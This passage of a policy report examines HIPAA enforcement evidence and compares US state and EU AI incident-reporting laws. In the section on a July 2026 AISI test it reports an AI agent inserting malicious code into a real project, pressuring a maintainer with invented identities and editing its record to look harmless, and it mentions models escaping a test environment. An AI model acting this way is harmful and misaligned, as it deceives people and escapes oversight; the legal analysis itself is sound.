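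Under the Fourth Circuit's approach, a fine for a missing risk analysis looks fairly safe from challenge, because common-law courts never heard claims that a clinic had failed to assess its security risks, and OCR doesn't have to show an injury. A fine for disclosing a patient's private information is more open to challenge because it resembles a private lawsuit for breach of confidence. The Fifth Circuit's approach could threaten both fines, since HHS would need to show that officials have long decided such matters without courts.

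In *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the Supreme Court gave agencies another way to defend their fines. It held that an agency can order a company to pay without violating the Seventh Amendment if the order isn't binding and the government must still prove its case to a jury before collecting. HIPAA's process doesn't seem to qualify. Under HHS's regulations, an organization that OCR sues for an unpaid fine can't raise any defense in court that it raised, or could have raised, at the agency hearing. The government can also deduct the fine from money it owes the organization.

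The Supreme Court has agreed to hear another case, *Sun Valley Orchard*, about fines the Labor Department imposed on a farm. Its decision may clarify which penalties involve public rights. If OCR lost its power to impose fines, it could still ask organizations to settle, but they would have much less reason to agree. Congress might then have to let OCR sue for penalties in federal court, as state attorneys general already can.

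A HIPAA case on this question may not come soon. Most organizations that OCR fined in 2024 waived their hearings, and HHS's *Notice of Final Determination* records that Warby Parker also gave up court review. The median payment is about $214,000, which is too little for most organizations to justify years of constitutional litigation.

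## Did enforcement make health organizations safer or only better documented?

Nobody has shown that OCR's penalties made health organizations much safer. The best evidence for deterrence is that vendors' reported breaches fell slightly after vendors became directly liable in 2013, while those of health care providers rose by 70%. Most organizations did not document their risks adequately either. When OCR checked in 2016 and 2017, more than ten years after the duty to analyze risk took effect, only about one covered entity in seven could show an adequate analysis.

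### Security tools that didn't prevent breaches

A hospital can buy a security product without changing how its staff work. Researchers call this symbolic adoption, as opposed to substantive adoption, in which the hospital builds the product into its daily routines. Angst, Block and colleagues, in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (2017), tested whether the difference affects breaches. They followed more than 5,000 US hospitals from 2005 to 2013 and found 938 breaches. They measured investment in security by counting how many technologies each hospital had from a list that included firewalls, encryption and fingerprint scanners.

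The researchers couldn't observe which hospitals were symbolic adopters, so they inferred it with a statistical model that sorted the hospitals into two groups by how their likelihood of a breach changed over the nine years. For-profit, faith-based, older and smaller hospitals, and members of smaller hospital systems, were more likely to be in the group the researchers labeled symbolic. Teaching hospitals were more likely to be in the substantive group, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

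More security technology was not associated with fewer breaches in either group. In the symbolic group, hospitals with more of it became more likely to have a breach over time. In the substantive group, hospitals with more of it were more likely to have a breach at the start, but the later increase was too small to distinguish from zero. By 2013, the predicted likelihood of a breach that year was about 38 percentage points higher for a symbolic adopter with an average amount of security technology than for a substantive one.

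That gap is surprisingly large, because only about 2% of the hospitals had a breach in 2013. If the prediction is roughly right, the symbolic group could have included at most about one hospital in 18. The study would then describe a severe problem in a small minority of hospitals.

The bigger weakness is that the labels are an interpretation. The researchers didn't check whether the "symbolic" hospitals had trained their staff less or left their tools unused. They put hospitals in that group because of their breach records, and a hospital's breaches could have increased for other reasons. They also counted every hospital in a system as breached when the system had a breach, which gave them 515 breached hospitals for 2005 to 2010. Earlier researchers using the same databases had counted 234. Hospitals with better tools may also detect more of the breaches they have. Angst and colleagues did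 test whether breaches were causing hospitals to buy more security, and the results barely changed.

The study doesn't measure enforcement, so it can't show what these hospitals would have done without the threat of a penalty. It does suggest that a regulator can't judge a hospital's security by counting the security products it uses. Related research on hospitals found that security investments reduced breaches more when they were voluntary than when they followed outside pressure.

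### Vendors after 2013

The 2013 change in the law allows a more direct test because it made vendors directly liable that September, while covered entities such as hospitals and insurers had already been liable for years. *Profiles in patient privacy protection* (Yaraghi and Gopal, 2018), a Brookings Institution paper, uses covered entities as a comparison group. Its data cover 1,819 large breaches reported between October 2009 and January 2017, 279 of them at vendors.

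Vendors averaged 3.57 large breaches a month before the deadline and 2.84 after it, while the average for health care providers rose from 13.27 to 22.57. Yaraghi and Gopal estimated from the widening gap between vendors and covered entities that the new rules had prevented 165 vendor breaches, which would have affected about 17 million people.

The estimate depends heavily on what would have happened without the rules. Vendors had roughly 114 large breaches in the 40 months after the deadline, so the estimate implies that they would otherwise have had about 280, nearly double their earlier monthly rate. If their breaches had instead grown by 70%, as providers' did, the rules would have prevented about 130, which is still a large effect. But the decline in vendors' breaches was too small to rule out chance, so the case for deterrence depends on assuming that they would have had more breaches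 without the rules. The widening gap was also statistically significant at the usual 5% level in only one of three versions of the analysis.

The 2013 rules also changed what counted as a breach, which complicates the comparison with providers. Previously, organizations didn't have to report an incident if they judged that it posed no significant risk of harm. The new rules replaced that test with today's presumption that an incident is a breach. Some of the increase among providers may therefore reflect stricter reporting, which would have widened the gap even if vendors' security hadn't improved.

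If the rules did work, they probably worked through the threat of penalties, since OCR didn't announce its first settlement with a vendor until June 2016. Hospitals may also have demanded more from their vendors once both sides were liable. Yaraghi and Gopal expected further gains from OCR's plan to investigate more breaches affecting fewer than 500 people. OCR opened only two reviews of such breaches in 2024, so that prediction hasn't been tested much.

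### Which hospitals benefit from compliance

Enforcement may help some organizations and do little for others. Kwon and Johnson (2013), in *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, used data from 243 hospitals to estimate how compliance and security affect each other. Better compliance significantly improved actual security in hospitals with immature security operations but had no effect where those operations were mature. This is plausible, because a hospital with no security team can learn a lot from a list of requirements, while an experienced team has probably done most of what is on it.

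*Security practices and regulatory compliance in the healthcare industry* (2013), by the same researchers, examined which practices are associated with compliance. It surveyed 250 health organizations by telephone and sorted them into leaders, followers and laggers. The groups differed more in nontechnical practices than in technology. The most compliant hospitals balanced technical and nontechnical practices, and stood out for their training and for how they managed breaches at outside companies.

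Both studies measured how compliant the organizations believed they were. A hospital that trains its staff in HIPAA every year may consider itself more compliant whether or not its data is safer. The finding about immature hospitals is stronger evidence because it links perceived compliance to breaches.

It also seems to conflict with Angst and colleagues, whose symbolic group included more small and old hospitals, the kind one might expect to have immature security. But Angst and colleagues counted products, while Kwon and Johnson measured compliance more broadly. A small hospital might gain a lot from training and written procedures but very little from more software.

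### What OCR's audits found

By 2016, most covered entities had been required for 11 years to analyze their risks. OCR asked 63 of them, along with 41 vendors, to show their analyses. It rated each from 1 (full compliance) to 5 (no serious attempt). According to HHS's *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020), nine covered entities (14%) and seven vendors (17%) got a 1 or a 2. No covered entity got a 1, and more than half got a 4 or a 5.

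OCR audited another 103 covered entities on privacy and breach notification. The table shows the share that received a rating of 1 or 2 for each duty. The shares for three of the duties are slightly low because a few organizations had no website or no breach to report.

| Duty | Covered entities audited | Rated 1 or 2 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post the privacy notice prominently online | 103 | 75 | 73% |
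| Notify patients of a breach on time | 103 | 73 | 71% |
| Put the required content in the privacy notice | 103 | 36 | 35% |
| Put the required content in breach letters | 103 | 29 | 28% |
| Analyze risks | 63 | 9 | 14% |
| Give patients access to their records | 103 | 11 | 11% |
| Reduce risks | 63 | 4 | 6% |

Organizations did best on simple duties that outsiders can easily check. Nearly three-quarters posted a privacy notice where patients could find it, but only about a third had a notice with adequate content, even though HHS offers a free model notice. This looks a lot like symbolic compliance, which means adopting the documents and tools a rule requires without changing how the organization works.

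The risk analysis files were often worse. Some organizations sent template manuals with no sign that anyone had adapted or used them. Others sent irrelevant papers, including a description of a patient's prescription coverage and a sign-off page for a conflict-of-interest policy. Some assumed that buying a security product satisfied the whole Security Rule. Many relied on outside firms, whose analyses frequently failed OCR's test, as lawyers had complained in Mondaq. Some organizations identified real risks but did nothing about them. For example, they planned to encrypt their data and never did.

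These results may make the organizations look somewhat worse than they were. Organizations had ten business days to respond, and 20 of the 56 that commented on their risk analysis findings said they had misunderstood the law or OCR's request. More than half of the audited providers were individual practitioners or their practices, so the figures describe small offices better than hospital chains. OCR reviewed only documents, so an organization with good security and poor records would have failed.

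In 2024, 14 of the 15 Security Rule cases that ended in payment involved a deficient risk analysis, and the audits suggest that this share wasn't unusual. Many of those cases began with incidents between 2017 and 2019. If 86% of covered entities lacked an adequate analysis around that time, a random group of 15 would include about 13 without one. OCR may therefore find this violation at almost any organization it investigates, and the violation alone can't explain why some organizations pay and most don't.

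Roger Severino, then OCR's director, took the results as support for more enforcement, arguing in the HHS (2020) announcement that they "confirm the wisdom" of OCR's focus on hacking and on access to records. A critic could reply that OCR had been collecting settlements since 2008 and had found the same weaknesses in its 2012 audits, so enforcement had achieved little. The audits can't settle this because OCR didn't compare organizations that had reason to fear a penalty with organizations that didn't.

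Some published figures look far more encouraging. *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (Park and Hastings, 2025) puts HIPAA compliance at about 92%. It divides the 22 penalty cases of 2022 by an estimated 2.5 to 3 million organizations, multiplies the result by 10,000 and subtracts it from one. The compliance rate depends on the multiplier, and using 100,000 would have given a rate between 12% and 27%. The method also treats weaker enforcement as better compliance. The estimated rate rose to about 95% in 2023 because penalty cases fell to 13, and it would reach 100% if OCR stopped penalizing anyone.

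### Why the rise in breaches proves little

Large breaches rose by 102% between 2018 and 2023, and those involving hacking rose by 239%, according to Medical Economics' *How health care providers can stay compliant with HIPAA audit changes*. OCR wrote in 2023 that the large breaches reported that year had affected more than 88 million people, up 60% from the year before, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OCR missed opportunities to prevent health information breaches*.

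The kind of breach has changed too much to conclude that enforcement failed. Choi and Johnson (2017), in *Do Hospital Data Breaches Reduce Patient Care Quality?*, counted 264 cases of a hospital having a breach in a given year between 2011 and 2015. Just over half involved loss or theft, and only 9% involved hacking. Encrypting a laptop protects its data if the laptop is lost, but doesn't stop an intruder who has an employee's password. Hospitals may have become much better at preventing loss and theft while criminals got better at hacking.

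HHS also lowered the yearly penalty caps in 2019, and the average payment fell, so weaker enforcement could just as easily explain the rise in breaches. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how breaches changed in similar organizations that HIPAA doesn't cover. The 9% fall in the number of large breaches in 2024 isn't good evidence of success either, because the Change Healthcare attack happened that year.

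### Who decides what gets reported and written down

Breach counts also depend on the organizations that do the reporting. After an incident, a hospital's own staff do the assessment that can excuse it from notifying anyone. For a large incident, their answer also determines whether OCR automatically investigates, so the hospital has an incentive to conclude that it need not report.

OCR's audits suggest that many incidents are never reported. Of the 41 vendors, 32 said they had never had a breach, compared with only five of the 103 covered entities. Some vendors handle little patient data and may well have been right. But many vendors told OCR they hadn't understood that they had to report breaches. Angst and colleagues cite an estimate that organizations discover only one breach in ten.

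This makes it hard to interpret any fall in reports after a penalty or a new law. Direct liability may have made vendors more careful with data or more reluctant to call an incident a breach, and Yaraghi and Gopal's data can't distinguish the two. Liability could also have increased reports, because it gave vendors a reason to report breaches they would once have ignored.

Lawyers influence what an organization writes down after a cyberattack. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, draws on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others. It describes lawyers acting as intermediaries between the victim and its investigators so that attorney-client privilege or a related protection will keep the findings out of later lawsuits. Lawyers often tell investigators not to recommend improvements and limit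 who inside the organization can see the conclusions, so the people who run the network may never learn how the intruder got in.

The interviews covered cyberattacks in general, so they can't show how often this happens in health care. Privilege also has limits under HIPAA, because an organization can't comply with the Security Rule while keeping its risk analysis secret from OCR, and it must document security incidents and their outcomes. But it could still analyze its risks in detail and record little about the incidents that occur.

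### Can security repairs harm patients?

Choi and Johnson studied another possible cost. They compared hospitals that had a breach with others, in a panel of 2,619 hospitals, and looked at the share of heart attack patients who died within 30 days. In the year after a breach, that share rose by 0.34 percentage points relative to what the researchers would otherwise have expected. After two years the difference was 0.45 points. This amounts to three to five extra deaths per 1,000 patients, on top of roughly 150. (The paper's discussion gives 34 to 45 per 1,000, which is a decimal error.)

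They suspect the repairs are responsible. New passwords, automatic logouts and unfamiliar software can delay a doctor who needs a chart immediately. A later version of the study found that patients waited up to 2.7 minutes longer for an electrocardiogram, the test that detects a heart attack, according to TMLT's *Study shows increased cyber security can affect patient outcomes*. Security Magazine quotes the study's warning that corrective actions required by HHS may also affect the quality of care.

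OCR's settlements probably didn't cause the extra deaths, though, because the deaths appeared one to three years after a breach, while a settlement and its corrective action plan typically come after more than five. Hospitals do make changes earlier, sometimes while OCR is investigating, but Choi and Johnson didn't observe those changes. They also found no stronger effect after larger breaches, where one would expect more extensive repairs. Other research found that the in-hospital death rate among heart attack patients fell by about one percentage point over the longer term after a breach, possibly because hospitals had installed better systems. The evidence is too mixed to establish that enforcement slows care.

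### Credit for security practices

In January 2021 Congress tried to give organizations a reason to improve their security before an incident. It passed the law that requires OCR to consider an organization's recognized security practices over the previous 12 months. These include practices based on the cybersecurity framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, and on the health industry guidance that HHS helped develop. OCR can reduce a fine, as it did by 20% for Providence Medical Institute, ask for less in a settlement or end an audit early. It can't increase a fine because an organization lacks these practices.

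The credit saved Providence $60,000. OCR doesn't itemize settlements, so there may be other discounts that nobody outside the negotiations knows about.

A discount of this size probably doesn't change much. Twenty percent of the median 2024 payment would be about $43,000, and an organization saves that only if OCR penalizes it, which is unlikely. Ending an audit early is worth even less because OCR audits so few organizations. The credit also creates more paperwork, because the organization has to prove what it was doing for those 12 months.

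### In defense of paperwork

A risk analysis can still be useful. By listing its systems, a hospital can find servers it had forgotten and update them. HHS notes that organizations without a proper analysis couldn't connect their security plans to actual risks. It presents one small provider in the audits as an example of organizations whose safeguards improved. The provider's analysis was inadequate in 2010, much better in 2013 and comprehensive in 2015.

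A federal program paid hospitals to adopt electronic records and required them to do a security risk analysis. Hospitals that attested to meeting its first set of standards had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, though no further improvement the next year. Their accidental internal breaches increased at first and later fell. This is some evidence that attestation isn't always an empty exercise, but the program required much more than a risk analysis, so the analysis may not have caused the improvement.

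A regulator also needs something it can check. If OCR penalized organizations only for being hacked, it would punish some careful hospitals and miss careless ones that had not been attacked yet. A written analysis at least lets an investigator ask what the organization knew and what it did next. Jackson Health's own analyses, for example, showed investigators that serious threats had persisted from one year to the next.

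## What do AI incident laws require, and what do they let regulators punish?

The AI incident laws mainly let regulators punish companies for missing documents, unreported incidents, false statements and broken safety promises. None of the three US state laws punishes a company simply because its model hurt someone. Harm matters mostly in deciding whether a company must report an event, because most events are reportable only if they did real damage.

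### The three state laws

The California Legislature acted first with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. It applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including those used for later fine-tuning. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

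SB 53 requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents too, but its fines apply only to large developers. New York and Illinois copied both thresholds and the limit on fines.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. A State Assembly analysis called it a "very light-touch approach," much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a substantial amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (New York State Assembly, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

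Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. It also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but two of its main duties, publishing a safety framework and hiring an auditor, don't begin until 2028.

The three laws require large developers to produce much the same documents. The most important is the frontier AI framework, a public document about how the company manages catastrophic risk. It must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles risks from using its own models internally. The company must also publish a transparency report with each new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of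 catastrophic risk from internal use.

All three laws let a company meet the state's reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard, if the state has designated one. Congress hasn't created a regime of this kind, though several bills to set up a frontier AI regulator in the Commerce Department were pending in early December 2026.

### What counts as an incident

The state laws list the same four kinds of "critical safety incident":

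- someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and not during a test designed to provoke that behavior

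A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

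These definitions leave out a lot. If a foreign spy agency copied a company's most capable model and nobody was hurt, the theft alone wouldn't be reportable. On the most natural reading, an autonomous cyberattack that destroyed $900 million of property but injured no one wouldn't be reportable either. Only the fourth category covers near misses, and a developer can dispute whether the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

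HIPAA presumes that an impermissible disclosure is a breach, so clinics often have to report events that may not have hurt anyone. An AI developer has to report an event only if it fits one of the four categories.

The states differ more on timing. California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" an incident. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe it has. Illinois also allows 72 hours from reasonable belief. The New York and Illinois wording makes it harder for a developer to gain time by delaying a formal conclusion. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

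### The EU's two reporting duties

The EU's AI Act has one reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, in Article 73, and another for the most capable general-purpose models, in Article 55. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers only the Article 73 duty.

High-risk systems include AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers a malfunction or other incident that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of these outcomes:

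- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This threshold is far lower than the American one. One patient seriously harmed by a faulty diagnostic system could meet it, as could a hiring tool that illegally discriminates. Under Article 73, the provider (the EU's term for the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) generally has 15 days to report. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

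But the EU has postponed the high-risk rules. An amending regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026 moved the date for stand-alone systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that AI built into regulated products such as medical devices got 12 more months, which moves its date to August 2028. Article 73 depends on the high-risk category, so it should have little practical effect before those dates.

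The dates for Article 55 of the EU AI Act did not change. The article applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk," which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay." These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2, 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

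A voluntary code of practice adds reporting deadlines of five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the code's duties to track and report incidents cover a model's whole lifecycle, and the Commission accepts the code as an adequate way to show compliance.

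The table compares the five sets of duties.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Article 73 | EU Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits in 2028 | In practice, December 2, 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| Who is bound | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of models with systemic risk |
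| Incident | Four kinds, three of which require harm | Same as California | Same as California | Death or other serious harm, or breach of fundamental-rights duties | "Serious incidents" involving the model |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or less for the gravest incidents | Without undue delay |
| Main documents | Framework, transparency reports, internal-risk summaries | Same, plus a disclosure statement | Same as New York, plus an audit report | Risk management records, technical documentation | Model documentation, evaluations, incident records |
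| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | For most high-risk duties, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | Mainly national authorities | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Independent audits | No | No | Yearly from 2028 | Outside assessment of some systems before sale | No yearly audit |
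| Incident reports public? | No, only anonymized totals | No, only anonymized totals | No, only anonymized totals | No | No |
| Can individuals sue? | Employees can, over retaliation | No | No | The Act gives no right to damages | The Act gives no right to damages |

The EU's percentage applies when it gives the larger sum, except for smaller companies. For a provider with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €300 million. The American maximum for a first violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, since a large developer by definition takes in more than $500 million.

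The state laws don't define what counts as one violation. If a court counted each day as a violation under SB 53, as OCR does under HIPAA, the penalty for a framework that was a month late could reach $30 million, compared with a limit of $1 million if it counted each document. The statutes base the amount on severity but set neither a daily rate nor a yearly cap.

### Who enforces the state laws, and who pays for it

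OCR can impose a fine itself, but under the state AI laws, the attorney general has to sue and persuade a court to impose the main penalties. The New York and Illinois laws state that they create no private right to sue. California's law doesn't say this, but like Illinois's, it lets only the attorney general sue for these penalties.

New York and Illinois each give an agency one small power to impose penalties directly. The agency is a new office in the Department of Financial Services in New York and the state's emergency management agency in Illinois. A large developer must file a disclosure statement that identifies its owners and contacts. After notice and a hearing, the agency can fine the developer $1,000 for each day the statement is missing or a falsehood in it goes uncorrected.

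These two states also make large developers pay for administering the law, and the agencies set each developer's share. Illinois requires each large developer to hire its own auditor, so audits there don't depend on a public budget the way OCR's do. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit requirement the most significant difference between Illinois and the other two states.

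The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has materially deviated, and how well its internal controls work. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary. The law punishes a developer for not having an audit. An unfavorable audit isn't a separate violation, but it would give the attorney general a list of possible violations to investigate.

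Regulators may also hear from people other than the developer. All three states must provide a way for the public to report incidents, although officials don't have to review those reports. California and Illinois protect employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law. Both states also require an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates for the employee, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents these requirements as going beyond California's law. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

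### What regulators can punish

The table lists the main failures and shows whether an investigator could prove each from documents alone, without reconstructing what a model did or what its developer knew.

| Failure | Where it is punishable | Can documents alone prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Causing harm | Not in itself under any of these laws | No |
| Missing or incomplete document | All three states and the EU | Usually |
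| Missing or late incident report | All three states and the EU | Sometimes |
| Breaking one's own framework | All three states | Sometimes |
| False or misleading statement | All three states; in the EU, mainly statements to regulators | Rarely |
| No independent audit | Illinois | Yes |
| No disclosure statement | New York and Illinois | Yes |

A missing framework is the simplest case, because the developer has to publish the document on its website. Anyone can look for it and check it against the list of ten topics. Unlike OCR, an AI regulator could therefore discover that a document is missing without waiting for an incident.

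A vague document is harder to judge because the state laws punish the failure to publish a "compliant" document but set no standard like HIPAA's "accurate and thorough." California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York's wording would give its attorney general a better argument against a vague framework. New York's new office can also write regulations and consider further reporting requirements.

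To prove that a report was late, an investigator needs to know when the company learned enough for the reporting deadline to start running. The company's emails and incident logs might show this, but the company and the regulator could still disagree about whether the event was an incident. To settle that, someone would have to establish whether a model had caused an injury or whether its deception had increased catastrophic risk.

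Of the duties in the AI laws, a company's duty to follow its own framework goes furthest beyond paperwork. MD Anderson successfully argued that it had an encryption policy and tool, even if some staff ignored them. That defense would be much weaker under the AI laws, because a company that promised in its framework to encrypt model weights would break the framework if its engineers left a copy unencrypted.

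How easily a regulator can prove such a breach depends on what the company promised. If its framework commits it to an outside evaluation before each release, an investigator can ask for the evaluator's report and check the date. If the framework promises "appropriate safeguards", the regulator would probably need expert evidence about what was appropriate. The company writes its own framework, so it has considerable control over how easy its promises are to check.

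In Illinois, the duty to write and follow a framework begins in 2028, but the penalty section has no start date of its own. The attorney general might therefore try to penalize a developer in 2027 for violating a framework it had published for California. A court would probably reject this, since Illinois wouldn't yet require the developer to follow any framework.

False statements are the hardest violations to prove. The state laws forbid frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. Large developers also can't mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. But a statement isn't a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, so an investigator would need evidence of the truth and of what the company knew or should have known at the time.

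EU law gives regulators more room to punish poor safety work itself. A provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model using methods that reflect the state of the art, and assess and mitigate its risks. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks these rules, refuses a request for information, or answers one misleadingly. It could therefore fine a company for an inadequate evaluation even if the company had published everything it promised. This is closer to what OCR does when it rejects a clinic's risk analysis.

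### Developers and deployers

A hospital that uses a chatbot to summarize patient records is a deployer. It didn't train the model, and none of the three state frontier laws requires it to report anything. (The laws themselves use "deploy" differently, to mean a developer making a model available to others.) Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) notes that the law doesn't cover ordinary business users but expects it to affect their vendor contracts and incident planning.

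In the EU, deployers of high-risk systems have their own duties under Article 26. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, the reporting duty in Article 73 applies to the deployer too. These duties were postponed with the other high-risk rules.

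In 2024, Colorado became the first US state to pass a broad law on high-risk AI. As passed, it required deployers to manage the risk of discrimination in decisions about things like jobs, loans and housing, and to notify the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system had caused such discrimination. In 2025, before the law took effect, the legislature delayed it while lawmakers debated changes.

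For many deployers, the rules of their own industry matter more. If an AI diagnostic tool is a medical device, US rules require its manufacturer to report deaths and serious injuries to the Food and Drug Administration, generally within 30 days. A hospital that uses the device must report a related death to both the agency and the manufacturer within ten working days. If the hospital's chatbot exposes patient records, the hospital answers to OCR under HIPAA, regardless of who built the model.

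Industry rules can also replace part of the EU's AI incident reporting. Financial firms already report major technology incidents under a separate EU law. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that AI incidents in financial services would require an additional report under the AI Act only if they involved fundamental rights. For example, a bank would have to report a system that discriminated in approving loans.

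### A real incident under these definitions

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave AI agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network, running it 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of these runs. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

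In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It used several invented identities to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

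AISI isn't a frontier developer, so the state laws don't bind it. Suppose a large frontier developer had run the same test on its own model in New York in January 2027. The first three kinds of incident wouldn't apply, because nobody stole the model's weights, nobody was injured, and no catastrophe occurred.

The fourth kind comes closer, because the agent used deception. But it deceived a software maintainer, and the law covers deception "against the frontier developer" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. AISI found that no agent tried to break out of its test environment or attack AISI's own systems. If the agent had instead hidden its activity from the company testing it, the exception for tests might not have applied, because this test was designed to measure hacking skill and not to provoke deception of the developer. The company would still have had to judge whether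 the behavior showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

The developer probably wouldn't have had to report the attack under the New York, California or Illinois laws, which share a definition of critical safety incident that the attack doesn't seem to fit. An outside test can still trigger the duty to report, because the laws cover any critical safety incident "pertaining to" a developer's frontier models.

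The EU result is less certain but probably the same. Article 73 wouldn't apply, because a general-purpose model in a hacking test isn't a high-risk system and the high-risk rules aren't in force yet. Article 55 could apply to the developer, but the Act's definition of a serious incident requires one of the harmful outcomes. A regulator might argue that deceiving real people broke an obligation that protects fundamental rights, but AISI's account doesn't clearly establish that. TNW identified the same gap in a different case, where no reporting deadline obviously applied because the model misbehaved without concrete consequences.

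Testing creates a further problem in the EU. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers disagree about how this applies to another event that July, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the exemption probably puts the event outside the reporting rules. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider it reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

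The exemption would be a weaker defense for Mythos 5. Anthropic already offered the model through an invitation-only program, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, so a regulator could argue that it was on the market. This issue doesn't arise under the state laws because they cover models from the start of training, and their reporting forms include a question about whether an incident involved internal use.

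A state could still have punished the developer in this example if it had broken a promise in its own framework. AISI acknowledged that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test live. If the company's framework had promised live monitoring of such tests, the attorney general could have sought up to $1 million for the broken promise, even though the company never had to report the attack.

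## What have regulators penalized in AI cases so far?

In the AI cases decided so far, regulators have mostly penalized companies for giving officials or customers incomplete or misleading information. They penalized no company simply for injuring someone, which fits OCR's record. But only one case, against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, was mainly about a failure to assess risk. As of December 5, 2026, no regulator appears to have announced a penalty under California's SB 53 or the EU's AI Act.

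### The crash report that left out the dragging

Since June 2021, an order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. Under the version in force in 2023, a company had to file a report within one day of learning of a crash and update it on the tenth day. The form called for a written description of what happened before, during and after the crash.

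On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors. The car hit her and stopped. Its detection system didn't register that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA in a video call the next morning and didn't mention the dragging. They tried to show a video of it, but that part failed to play, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day, but its one-day and ten-day reports both left out the dragging. Cruise first described the dragging in a report on November 3, a month after the crash.

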